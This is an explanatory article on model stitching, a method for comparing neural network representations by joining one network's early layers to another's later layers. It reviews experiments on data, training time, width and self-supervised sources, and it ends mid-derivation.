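# Model stitching from stronger networks into weaker ones

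## How one network's early layers are tested inside another

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher takes the early layers of one network, joins them to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and measures how well the combined network does a task such as naming the object in a photograph. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in a computer vision paper, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), to find out whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information.

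Suppose that network B classifies images more accurately than network A. Stitching tests whether B's early layers can replace A's. If B has learned a better version of what A has learned, the replacement should work and raise A's accuracy. But B may process images in its own way, in which case its early layers are of no use to the rest of A. Comparing the two networks' accuracies does not show which is true. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that networks with similar outputs can have quite dissimilar activations.

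### From layers to a stitched network

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a new set of numbers. Each later layer takes the previous layer's numbers and produces another set, and the last layer's output is the answer, such as a score for each of ten categories. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the activations at a given depth are the network's representation of the input at that depth. Cutting the network at any depth therefore divides it into a part that produces a representation and a part that turns the representation into an answer.

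Stitching recombines such parts. The source network supplies the early layers and the target network supplies the later ones. (Many papers call them the "bottom" and "top" networks.) Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, use the following procedure, with B as the source and A as the target:

1. Train both networks and freeze them, so that none of their weights change from here on.
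2. Choose a depth ℓ. Keep B's layers up to ℓ and A's layers after ℓ.
3. Insert a stitch layer, a simple map that converts B's activations into input for A's later layers.
4. Train the stitch layer, and nothing else, on the task's training set.
5. Measure the error of the composite on test images and compare it with the error of A.

The form of the stitch layer depends on the architecture. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid of positions over the image, with one number per channel at each position. Each channel can be thought of as the response to some visual pattern. The stitch layer is usually a 1×1 convolution, which computes each output channel at a position as a weighted sum of the input channels at that position, using the same weights everywhere. It can reorder, mix and rescale channels, but it cannot move information from one part of the image to another. A transformer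 handles an image as a sequence of patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. Its stitch layer is a linear map applied to each token separately.

Stitch layers are small. A 1×1 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 4,096 weights, and the 768-by-768 token-wise map that Bansal and colleagues used in their vision transformer has about 590,000. Their size matters because a powerful enough stitch layer could learn to turn any representation into any other, and the score would then reflect the stitch layer's own learning. One can also fold a 1×1 convolution into the neighbouring layer, so the composite has the same architecture as an ordinary network. Bansal and colleagues also tried wider convolutions, up to 9×9, on two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the test error hardly changed.

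### The stitching penalty and its sign

Write r for the representation that the source supplies, s for a stitch layer, S for the family of stitch layers allowed, A with the subscript >ℓ for the target's layers after depth ℓ, and a script L for the error on the task. Bansal and colleagues define the error of the stitched network as

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A)=\inf_{s\in S}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)$$

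The circles stand for composition and read from right to left: the input goes through r, then through s, then through the rest of A. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest error that any stitch layer in the family can achieve or approach. The stitching penalty is this error minus the error of the intact target:

$$\text{stitching penalty}=\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

If A alone gets 10 percent of test images wrong and the stitched network gets 13 percent wrong, the penalty is 3 points. If the stitched network gets 8 percent wrong, the penalty is −2 points and B's early layers have improved A. So r is at least as good as A's own first ℓ layers when the penalty is zero or negative. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak mistakenly write "non-negative" here, even in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The word would fit test accuracy, which they give as an example of the loss and where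 higher is better, but the infimum would then pick out the worst stitch layer. Their appendix correctly calls a gain a negative penalty.

In practice, researchers approximate the infimum by training the stitch layer with gradient descent on the training set, then estimate the penalty on the test set. A large penalty can therefore mean either that the two networks are incompatible or that training failed to find a good stitch layer. A low penalty doesn't have this ambiguity, because it shows that a suitable stitch layer exists. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) got their most stable results by starting the training from a least-squares solution instead of random weights.

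The penalty is also specific to one task and one measure of error. If B beats A on ordinary photographs but loses to it on altered ones, which network is stronger depends on the photographs used to measure error.

### Reading a curve over depth

Experimenters usually repeat the procedure at many depths and plot the penalty against the position of the cut. The two ends of this curve are known beforehand. With the cut before the first layer, the stitched network is A, and the penalty is zero. With the cut after the last layer, it is B, and the penalty is B's error minus A's. If A's error is 20 percent and B's is 12 percent, the curve has to begin at 0 and end at −8 points, regardless of what is inside the two networks. Any better source network should therefore produce a gain when the cut is near the output, because its layers have nearly finished the classification by then.

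The first few layers are not very informative either. Bansal and colleagues stitched a network with random weights into a trained one and found a low penalty at the earliest cuts and a high one deeper in. Early layers evidently transform the image so little that even random ones work. Most of the information comes from the middle cuts, where B has done much of its processing and A still has much of its own to do. A negative penalty there means that A's frozen later layers perform better on B's activations than on the activations they were trained on.

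### What the stitch layer learns to do

There are two common criteria for training the stitch layer, and they can give different verdicts on the same pair of networks. Task-loss training adjusts the stitch layer so that the final answers of the stitched network come out right. For M training images x with labels y, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_{\text{task}}\big(A_{>\ell}(s(r(x_i))),\,y_i\big)$$

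where the task loss is, for instance, cross-entropy, the standard measure of how little probability a classifier gives to the correct label. Feature matching ignores the labels. It adjusts the stitch layer to reproduce the activations that the target itself has at the cut:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\lVert s(r(x_i))-A_{\le\ell}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

For a linear stitch layer, matching the target's activations at the cut is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Csiszárik and colleagues compared this method with training the stitch layer on the task loss, using pairs of networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. On ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, task-loss training brought the stitched network close to the target's accuracy. Least-squares matching did respectably at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. Mai, Zhang and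 colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, suggest that a close match can still fail because a small mismatch at the cut can grow as it passes through the target's frozen layers. They propose a variant, final feature matching, which compares activations at the end of the target instead of at the cut.

If feature matching succeeded perfectly, the stitched network would behave exactly like A and the penalty would be zero. Any improvement therefore has to come from what the stitch layer fails to match, and Mai and colleagues observe much the same in their own results. Task-loss training does not have this limit, because it favors any change that lowers the error. This freedom is also the main criticism of the method. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that it can rate a layer as more similar to some other layer than to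 itself.

### The self-stitch control

When a stitched network beats its target, the improvement may come from the source's early layers or from the stitch layer alone, since the stitch layer is itself trained on the task. The self-stitch control distinguishes these explanations by putting the same kind of stitch layer inside a single network, at the same depth, and training it with the same criterion on the same data.

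In theory, the lowest error that a network stitched to itself can reach under task-loss training is no higher than the intact network's, because the stitch layer could leave the activations unchanged. In practice, training can fall short of this. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in the journal version of *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, started such layers from random weights and found a modest loss of accuracy when they stitched layers of a network to themselves. When accuracy drops like this, the control shows how much of a positive penalty comes from imperfect optimisation.

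When a stitched network scores higher, the gain may come from training the stitch layer rather than from combining two networks. Mai and colleagues point out that earlier studies used the same dataset for the source, the target and the stitch layer, whereas large pretrained networks have learned from data other than the test task's. A stitch layer trained on the task can then raise the score by adapting a single network to it. As a control, they therefore train a stitch layer within the source alone and within the target alone, and they credit the combination with a gain only if the stitched network beats both. This is a much stricter test than beating the intact target.

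### Why not a simpler comparison

Plugging B's early layers straight into A, without a stitch layer, fails because the order of channels in a network is arbitrary. Even two networks that do exactly the same thing would not fit together if their channels were in a different order. When Lenc and Vedaldi tried connecting networks directly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error was above 99 percent, close to that of random guessing.

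At the other extreme, full fine-tuning keeps B's early layers and retrains all of A's later ones. This gives the later layers enough freedom to compensate for almost anything below them. Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained network, retrained the rest, and found that this method could fail to distinguish random early layers from trained ones. Fine-tuning therefore measures what a network can still learn on top of a representation, rather than whether an existing network can use it.

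A linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a representation, measures how easily categories can be read from it. This is a poor measure of early layers because categories are hardly ever linearly separable there, so the early layers of an excellent network will usually score below the late layers of a mediocre one. In a stitched network, the target's remaining layers decode the representation, and they are a far more powerful decoder than a linear probe.

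Then there are the similarity scores that compare activations without running anything through a second network. The best known is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For two representations φ and σ, its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(\varphi,\sigma)=\frac{\lVert\text{Cov}(\varphi(x),\sigma(x))\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\text{Cov}(\varphi(x))\rVert_F\cdot\lVert\text{Cov}(\sigma(x))\rVert_F}$$

The numerator combines the covariances between every activation of one network and every activation of the other over a set of test inputs. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two sets of activations have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale.

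Exchanging φ and σ doesn't change CKA, because transposing a matrix preserves its Frobenius norm. CKA can therefore show that two representations are far apart, but not that one is better, and its formula contains no labels that could be used to judge this. Stitching has a direction, so B's layers may work in A while A's fail in B. The 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues gives another example of how the two methods differ. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, though nothing useful has changed, whereas a stitch layer can give the extra coordinates zero weight. However, a stitching result holds only for the task on which it was measured, while CKA doesn't need a task.

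### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi took AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as their target and called the composites "Franken-CNNs". They used three sources of similar design. One had learned from ImageNet too, another from MIT Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and the last from a mixture of both. They trained the stitch layers with the task loss on ImageNet. Intact AlexNet gets 43 percent of images wrong when only its first guess counts, and the stitched networks had these error rates:

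| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet source | Places source | Mixed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first layers are practically interchangeable, even when one network was trained on scenes and the other on objects, but none of the sources improves AlexNet. By the fifth layer, performance drops by 22 points with the Places source, which fits the idea that later layers specialise in the task their network was trained on.

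In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together networks of different architectures and quality, and found some gains. AlexNet's error fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent when the last pooling layer of VGG16, a deeper network with an error of 28.5 percent, fed into it. This cut comes after all thirteen of VGG16's convolutional layers, and a better source should produce a gain when the cut is that late. AlexNet's layers nearly always made VGG16 worse. Lenc and Vedaldi call the one-way relation "coverage" and reserve "equivalence" for cases where the exchange works both ways.

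A better source did not always help, though. ResNet-50, with 24.6 percent error, is more accurate than VGG16, but its layers failed to replace VGG16's at most cuts and did well only near the top. Lenc and Vedaldi found that two layers were more likely to fit together when their grids had the same spatial resolution, and that matching resolution predicted success better than depth did. Failures between different architectures may therefore be due to mismatched resolution, which is one reason to prefer experiments in which source and target share a design.

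### Two predictions and their rival

Bansal and colleagues used the method to test more generally whether successful networks all learn roughly the same representations. They call this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, and derive two predictions from it. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that networks that perform well should be interchangeable even if they started from different weights or were trained on different objectives, so the penalty should stay near zero at every depth. The second, "more is better", is that more data, a larger network or longer training should produce better versions of the same representations, so giving a worse network the early layers of a better one should lower its error.

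The competing hypothesis is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run learns different internal representations. Two networks could then agree on nearly every image even though neither one's layers would work inside the other. This is plausible because a large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit its training data equally well, and nothing obvious forces different runs towards similar solutions. If the scenario were true, the stitching penalty in the middle layers would be large and positive, and using a more accurate source network would not help.

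Bansal and colleagues describe these as two extremes, and actual networks may well lie between them. They report that early layers from a network trained on more images improve one trained on fewer, as "more is better" predicts. Inferring shared representations from such a gain is less secure than predicting the gain from shared representations, because the gain would support the Anna Karenina scenario only to the extent that networks with unlike representations fail the same test.

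## More data, longer training and greater width on CIFAR-10

Bansal and colleagues tested the "more is better" prediction in three experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. One experiment varied the number of training images, another the number of epochs (passes through the training images), and the third the width of the network (channels per layer).

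All the networks are versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network built mainly from eight residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its layers. The standard version here has 64 channels in its first layer. Bansal and colleagues cut the networks only between blocks and joined the two parts with a 1×1 convolution trained on the task loss. They put batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and makes training easier, before and after the convolution.

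| Resource | Sources | Target | Effect on the target's error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 | 10,000 | Falls with the 25,000-image source | As low as 0 (5,000 against 25,000) |
| Epochs | 40, 80 and 160 | 80 | Falls with the 160-epoch source | High, no figure given (80 against 160) |
| Width | 0.25×, 1× and 2× | Narrower or wider than the source | Falls only when the source is the wider network | 0.7 to 0.9 (0.25× against 2×) |

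Bansal and colleagues describe the direction of each effect in words and leave its size to their plots.

### Why the better layers might not have fitted

The source's higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that its layers will improve the target's results, although Bansal and colleagues accept that many practitioners would have guessed that they would. The target's later layers are frozen after being trained with the target's own early layers, so they can only use information that arrives in roughly the form those layers produce.

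Bansal and colleagues give an example of how stitching could have failed. A network trained on few images might learn only simple features, such as whether there is sky or a horizontal line, while one trained on many images might learn only complex features, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. Suppose the weaker network's later layers recognise ships partly by the horizon. If the stronger network's activations at the cut contain no information about horizontal lines, no weighted sum of its channels will produce a horizon signal. The stitched network would then do badly on ships, even though the stronger network recognises them easily by other features.

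Bansal and colleagues conclude that there was no theoretical reason to expect compatibility, but this is a little too strong. The networks share an architecture and sort images into the same ten categories, and residual blocks make it easy to carry simple features from the first layers into the middle of the network. Bansal and colleagues also found that equally good networks trained on separate sets of images could be stitched together with little loss. The failure in their example was therefore possible, but probably less likely than success.

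### More training images

In the data experiment, the sources trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and the target on 10,000. According to the appendix, all the ResNets trained for 64,000 gradient steps, or 160 epochs on the full training set. If this schedule applied here too, the weaker sources had as much training as the stronger ones, but on fewer distinct images. The 25,000-image network would have trained on each image about 320 times, and the 5,000-image network about 1,600 times.

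All three sources were compatible with the target, and the 25,000-image source lowered the error below the intact target's. The choice of source made little difference at the first few cuts, but in the middle of the network, performance fell rapidly as the source's training set shrank.

The intact target, at zero on the plot, is not quite the right baseline for the 25,000-image curve. The stitched network differs from it in two ways: its early layers have learned from more images, and it contains a trained stitch layer. The 10,000-into-10,000 curve has the stitch layer without the better source. The benefit of the extra 15,000 images at depth ℓ is therefore the gap between the two curves:

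$$\Delta_\ell=\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_{25\text{K}};A)-\mathcal{L}_\ell(r_{10\text{K}};A)$$

A negative value means that the better source helped. The choice of baseline could bias this comparison in either direction. Stitching often hurts performance even when the networks are equally good. Bansal and colleagues report penalties of up to 3 points for networks that differ only in their starting weights. If the 10,000-image curve lies above zero for this reason, comparing the 25,000-image source with the intact target understates the better source's advantage. If the curve lies below zero, the stitch layer improves the target even without a better source, and the comparison overstates the advantage.

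The latter is a real possibility because the stitch layer may have been trained on more images than either network. Bansal and colleagues write that they fit it on "the train set of the task" and give no separate number for this experiment. Taken literally, that means all 50,000 images, five times as many as the target was trained on and twice as many as the best source. Even if both halves of a stitched network were trained on 10,000 images, the stitch layer would then have been trained on the other 40,000 as well. The layer is small but not negligible near the output, where the network has 512 channels and the stitching convolution has 262,144 weights.

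The extra images can't explain the whole pattern, though. The three sources had the same kind of stitch layer, presumably trained on the same images, but the results still follow the amount of data each source was trained on. If the stitch layer had accounted for most of the improvement, the 5,000-image source should also have benefited, but it fell behind at the middle cuts. Perhaps a stitch layer trained on plenty of labelled images can extract more from a good source than from a poor one, but this would still mean that the good source had more to extract.

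Fitting the stitch layer only on the target's own 10,000 images would remove the extra data. But a network's activations on images it has practically memorised can look quite different from its activations on new ones, so the stitch layer might fit patterns specific to the memorised images. It would be cleaner to fit every stitch layer on the same set of images, which none of the networks had seen, and then compare the curves.

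The paper is also inconsistent about how much data the target was trained on. The main text gives 10,000 images. The appendix cites the same plot twice, once as evidence that layers trained on more data are compatible with "the 5K model" and once as showing a 5,000-image source in a target trained on the full dataset. The main text is probably right, since it lists the sources and the target together, but the version published at NeurIPS doesn't resolve the inconsistency. If the target was trained on 5,000 images, the proper baseline would be the 5,000-image source, and the 10,000-image source would also count as a stronger network. The gain from 25,000 images would presumably be larger too, because the target would have more room to improve.

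### Which layers need the most images

From the way the curves separate in the middle, Bansal and colleagues infer that each layer has its own sample complexity, which is the number of examples it needs in order to learn something to a given standard. The standard in this case is that the rest of a good network can use the layer's output. They don't write out a definition, but their argument amounts to the following. Let r with the superscript (n) be the first ℓ layers of a network trained on n images, and let ε be the largest penalty one is willing to accept:

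$$n_\ell(\varepsilon)=\min\{\,n:\ \mathcal{L}_\ell(r^{(n)};A)-\mathcal{L}(A)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

This penalty is small for the first few layers and rises in the middle. It reflects all the layers up to the cut, so a high penalty after the fifth block could come from any of the first five blocks. To find the layers that are short of data, one has to look for where the penalty climbs as the cut moves deeper.

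A natural explanation is that edges and patches of colour occur in every photograph, so a few thousand images contain many examples, while wheels and ears occur in only some and vary more. However, the measure is not very informative about the first layers, because even random layers pass at the earliest cuts. By this definition the first layers' sample complexity might be zero, although training does change them. The middle layers give better evidence because random layers fail there.

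### Freeze training

If the outer layers of a network need few images, it should be possible to train them on a small sample, fix their weights, and use the full dataset only for the layers in between. Bansal and colleagues tried this. The appendix describes the procedure:

1. Train one ResNet-18 on 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and another on all 50,000.
2. Stitch the early layers of the 5,000-image network into the full-data network, and pick the layers at which the penalty is close to zero. These were layers 0 and 1.
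3. Stitch the other way round, with early layers from the full-data network and later layers from the 5,000-image network, and pick layers in the same way. These were layers 8, 9 and 11.
4. Freeze the five chosen layers and train the rest of the network on the full dataset.

The stitching penalty in step 3 must be measured against the error of the full-data network, because it is described as "close to zero" at late cuts. The usual penalty, measured against the target trained on 5,000 images, should be strongly negative there, since the stitched network consists almost entirely of the full-data network and should beat that target by a wide margin. On this reading, layers 8, 9 and 11 are the ones that work nearly as well when trained on 5,000 images as on 50,000, if they receive good input.

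The main text and the appendix also report different outcomes. In the main text, Bansal and colleagues freeze the first three and last three layers, about half of the network, and reach an accuracy within 2 percent of the original. In the appendix, they freeze five layers and the accuracy gap is up to about 3 percent.

A loss of either size leaves most of the accuracy intact, as Bansal and colleagues claim, but it isn't small by the standards of CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset usually gets about 5 percent of test images wrong, so losing 2 or 3 points increases the number of errors by roughly half. *Egeria* (2022), a paper on a system that speeds up training by freezing layers, puts the usual improvement from a new architecture or training method at less than one percent.

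A more serious problem is that the middle layers can adapt. This makes the test resemble fine-tuning, which can reach good accuracy even on top of untrained layers. Perhaps a network with the same five layers frozen at random values would also come within a few points of the original. Bansal and colleagues don't report that experiment or the reverse one, in which the middle layers are trained on 5,000 images and the outer ones on all 50,000. If the middle layers need the most data, the reversed network should do considerably worse. Without these comparisons, the result mainly shows that well-trained middle layers can make up for outer layers trained on little data.

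The idea of freezing layers during training comes from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which is named after the similarity measure it introduces. The researchers compared the layers of CIFAR-10 networks at different points in training with the same layers at the end. The layers near the input settled into their final form first, although the very top layers did not follow this order. The researchers then froze the lower layers one after another during training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

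Later work on freezing supports this order. *SmartFRZ* (2024) used CKA to judge when each layer had stabilised and found that the front layers generally did so sooner. Freezing layers on this basis saved 48 percent of the computation for a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, while keeping its accuracy. *Egeria* found that freezing too early can do substantial harm. These methods aim to freeze layers once they stop changing, and those layers have normally had the whole dataset to learn from. Bansal and colleagues instead froze layers that had seen a tenth of the images. Evidence that early layers settle quickly therefore makes their claim about sample complexity more plausible but does not test it directly.

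### Longer training

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues took a ResNet-18 after 40, 80 and 160 epochs of training and stitched each version's early layers into the 80-epoch version. The early layers from 160 epochs improved the 80-epoch version. The researchers also found that early layers converge sooner than later ones, consistent with Raghu and colleagues.

They consider the result nontrivial because a network's representations could have changed so much during long training that an earlier version of the network could no longer use them. How surprising this is depends on whether the versions come from one training run, which they probably do. The main text refers to "the model at" each epoch, and the appendix describes the 80-epoch network as the midpoint of training and the 160-epoch network as its end. One sentence in the appendix, about training networks with "the specified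 number of samples and epochs", could suggest separate runs, but the appendix also gives all the ResNets the same schedule of 64,000 steps.

If there was only one run, the 160-epoch network started its second half with the target's weights. A channel that responded to vertical edges at epoch 80 may well still do so at epoch 160, in the same position, so a stitch layer that changed almost nothing would already be a reasonable solution. Two independently trained networks don't start with their channels matched in this way. Bansal and colleagues cite a related finding by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that networks which share their starting weights and the first part of their training, and are then trained on the images in different orders, can end up joined by a straight line of low error through weight space. Shared early training evidently keeps networks closer together than independent training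 does.

The target network had already trained for 80 epochs, half of the full run, although Bansal and colleagues describe the final representations as compatible with those of "the early stage of training". Compatibility with a network trained for only two or three epochs would be much stronger evidence that the same representations persist and improve.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also complicates the comparison. It starts at 0.05 and is multiplied by 0.2 after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. With 64,000 steps in 160 epochs, these drops fall at epochs 80 and 120. The 80-epoch target is therefore taken just as the first drop occurs, while the 160-epoch source has had both. Networks commonly improve considerably right after a drop, as the smaller steps let them settle, so some of the effect attributed to longer training may come from smaller steps.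 The 40-epoch and 80-epoch networks were both trained at the high rate, so comparing them would better isolate training time, but this experiment uses the 40-epoch network only as a source for the stronger 80-epoch target.

Using a single run has the advantage that the 80-into-80 curve joins a network to itself, which makes it a self-stitch control. The difference between this curve and the 160-epoch curve isolates the effect of giving the later layers better input, with the stitch layer and its training data held constant. This is the best-controlled of the three experiments, though it was also the most likely to succeed.

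### Greater width

The third experiment compares ResNet-18s of the same depth with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard number of channels (16, 64 and 128 in the first layer). Bansal and colleagues found that early layers from a wider network improve a narrower one, but not the other way round.

Unlike the other two experiments, the width experiment also increases the network's size, because it replaces the early layers of a 0.25× network with those of a 2× network. The number of weights in a convolution grows with the product of its input and output channels, so the 2× network has about 64 times as many weights as the 0.25× network. The result still shows that the narrow network's later layers can use what the wide layers compute, but one would expect the stitched network to have an advantage because it is larger than the target.

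The stitch layer also has a different job in each direction. From wide to narrow, it forms 16 weighted sums of 128 channels in the first stage of the network, and it can choose whichever combinations serve the target best. In the opposite direction it has to fill 128 channels from only 16. As a matrix W it has 2,048 weights either way, and its rank is limited by the narrower side:

$$\operatorname{rank}(W)\le\min(16,128)=16$$

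A wide target therefore receives at most 16 independent signals at each position, however well the stitch layer is trained, while its own early layers could supply up to 128. This may partly explain why narrow sources don't help. Another reason is that at the end of the depth curve the stitched network becomes the source, so it has to be worse than a stronger target. The failure in the reverse direction would be more interesting if the penalties were much larger than the accuracy gap between the two networks, because that would suggest that the narrow network computes something the wide one can't use.

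A wide layer also has room for more of the features that training might discover, so a 2× source might contain most of the features a 0.25× network uses, along with many others. That would fit the "more is better" prediction, but in the sense that the wide network has more features rather than better versions of the same ones.

### What CKA gives for similar pairs

Bansal and colleagues also computed CKA for networks from each experiment. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 between the 0.25× and 2× networks, with the lowest values in the early layers. It fell as low as 0 between the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks, and was high between the networks trained for 80 and 160 epochs. Stitching showed an improvement in all three experiments, so the gains don't depend on a high CKA.

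Bansal and colleagues take this as a point in favour of stitching, since CKA can't show which of two representations is better. But the CKA near 0 is weaker evidence about the effect of data than it appears, because they also report values as low as 0 for networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Two networks each trained on 25,000 images might have a CKA just as low. Without that comparison, one can't attribute the low value to the difference in training data.

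Such low values might come from the block structure that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) describe in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* When they compared all pairs of layers within a network, they often found a long run of consecutive layers with almost identical representations. This block appears in networks that are large relative to their training set, and with less data it appears in narrower networks too. Its representations differ from one training run to the next. A ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 images is a likely candidate for having such a block, and its middle layers could then have a CKA near 0 with those of almost any other network. Bansal and colleagues don't test this explanation for their pair.

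The contrast between CKA and stitching for width is also weaker evidence than it appears. The appendix contrasts the small stitching penalty in the early layers with CKA, which is lowest there. But layers with random weights would also have a small penalty at such early cuts, so the penalty doesn't show that CKA has underestimated the similarity of the two networks.

Both measures may also be right. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes in small ResNets. They found that a stitched network can be highly accurate when the source's layers come from much deeper in the network than the ones they replace. They hypothesize that the stitch layer finds a representation that differs from the target's own but leads to similar answers. If that happens here, the 25,000-image layers could be useful to the weaker network and still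 be quite unlike its own, as a CKA near 0 suggests.

### Later tests

The data and training-time experiments both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and no published work appears to replicate either on another dataset or architecture. There are some related experiments on width, but none repeats the original design.

The closest result is in *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), which joins pretrained networks of different sizes so that a user can trade accuracy for speed. The paper uses DeiT, a family of vision transformers whose tiny, small and base versions score 72.1, 79.8 and 81.8 percent on ImageNet. Stitching narrow early layers to wide later ones did better than the reverse for most combinations. Wide-to-narrow stitching gave unstable results, especially between the small and base versions. The paper attributes this to the information lost when a wide representation passes into a narrower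 one.

This result does not contradict what Bansal and colleagues found, despite appearing to, because the two comparisons answer different questions. *Stitchable Neural Networks* compares where to put the wide layers for a given amount of computation. A wide-to-narrow network can do worse in that comparison and still beat the intact narrow network. The researchers also trained all the weights together for 50 epochs, with another network as a teacher, so the later layers could adjust to their new input. When they trained the stitch layers alone, which is closer to the original method, only some of the combinations did well. This suggests that frozen transformers of different widths don't fit together as reliably as the ResNets on CIFAR-10.

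In language models, a larger source has not yet improved a smaller target. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data. They measured the loss in predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Replacing the smaller model's early layers with the larger model's raised the loss by 17 percent in the Pythia family, 9.1 percent in GPT-2 and 8.3 percent in Gemma 2. In the opposite direction, the larger model's loss rose by 27, 11 and 39 percent. However, they fitted the stitch layers by feature matching, to avoid the computation of training through the later layers, and this method makes a gain unlikely. It is still unknown whether a wider source would help a smaller language model if the stitch were trained on the task loss.

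## Supervised and self-supervised networks

In the experiments on data, training time and width, the source and the target learned the same task from the same kind of labels. Changing the source's task is a harder test of shared representations. Bansal and colleagues stitched early layers from self-supervised networks, which had learned from images without labels, into a network trained on labels.

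### How the three methods train without labels

The self-supervised source networks were trained with SimCLR, SwAV or DINO. All three methods make altered copies of each image, called views, by cropping it at random, changing its colours and so on. The network learns to give matching outputs for views of the same image. It could do this trivially by giving every image the same output, so each method needs a way to prevent this.

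Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which compares images directly. A batch of N images yields 2N views. For view i, whose partner from the same image is view j, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i,j)}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

Here v is the network's output for a view, sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the outputs for two views of the same image are similar to each other and unlike the outputs for views of all other images. Researchers call this contrastive learning.

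SwAV, introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020), uses clusters instead of comparing views of an image directly. It gives each view a code, which records how strongly the view belongs to each of a set of learned "prototype" vectors, and trains the network to predict the code of one view from another view of the same image. SwAV computes the codes so that they spread each batch evenly over the prototypes, which rules out the trivial solution where every view gets the same code.

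*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO as self-distillation without labels. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for a different view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to keep them from becoming constant.

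### Reasons to expect different internals

A supervised network can treat two photographs of the same kind of dog as identical, but SimCLR is trained to tell them apart. SimCLR is also trained to ignore changes of colour that might help a supervised network. The two could therefore need quite different features.

Some older self-supervised networks differed from supervised ones in what their units detected. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) looked for units that respond to recognisable things and found that self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors.

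According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), the attention maps of a vision transformer trained with DINO match the true outlines of objects with a score of 45.9, against 27.3 for a supervised one. The DINO paper reports that information about object outlines does not emerge as clearly in convolutional networks. The stitching experiment used a convolutional DINO network, so it did not test the architecture in which this information is clearest.

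### Self-supervised layers in a supervised ImageNet network

All the networks in the main experiment were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The target was a standard supervised network, and the sources were published SimCLR, SwAV and DINO networks. Bansal and colleagues chose versions with a linear classifier on top of the self-supervised layers, rather than versions that had been fine-tuned throughout, so that every layer except the last had learned without labels. They report accuracies of 75 ± 1 percent for all the networks except SimCLR, which reached 68.8 percent.

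They found that all three sources were "stitching connected" to the supervised network at every depth. They plot the penalties by depth but don't list the values. In the abstract, they write that such networks can be stitched together "without drop in performance", but in a table they allow for "up to 5% error". Their definition of stitching connectivity only requires a test loss "comparable" to the target's and sets no threshold, so both statements may describe the same curves.

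The figure in the table is safer to rely on. The supervised network misclassifies about 25 percent of images, so a 5-point penalty would mean about a fifth more errors. The abstract also describes stitching networks "to each other", but the ImageNet experiment only stitched self-supervised sources to a supervised target.

It is not clear how much of the 5 points comes from the difference in training objective. The paper lists only one supervised ImageNet network, so there is no baseline like the one for different starting weights on CIFAR-10. Stitching two supervised ResNet-50s together might also lose a few points.

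The last cut deserves separate treatment, because a good result there follows from the linear accuracy that the sources already had. After the last residual block, the target has only an average over positions and a linear classifier left. The stitch layer treats all positions alike, so averaging before or after it makes no difference. Leaving out constant terms, the scores of the stitched network are

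$$\text{scores}(x)=C\,W\,\bar r(x)$$

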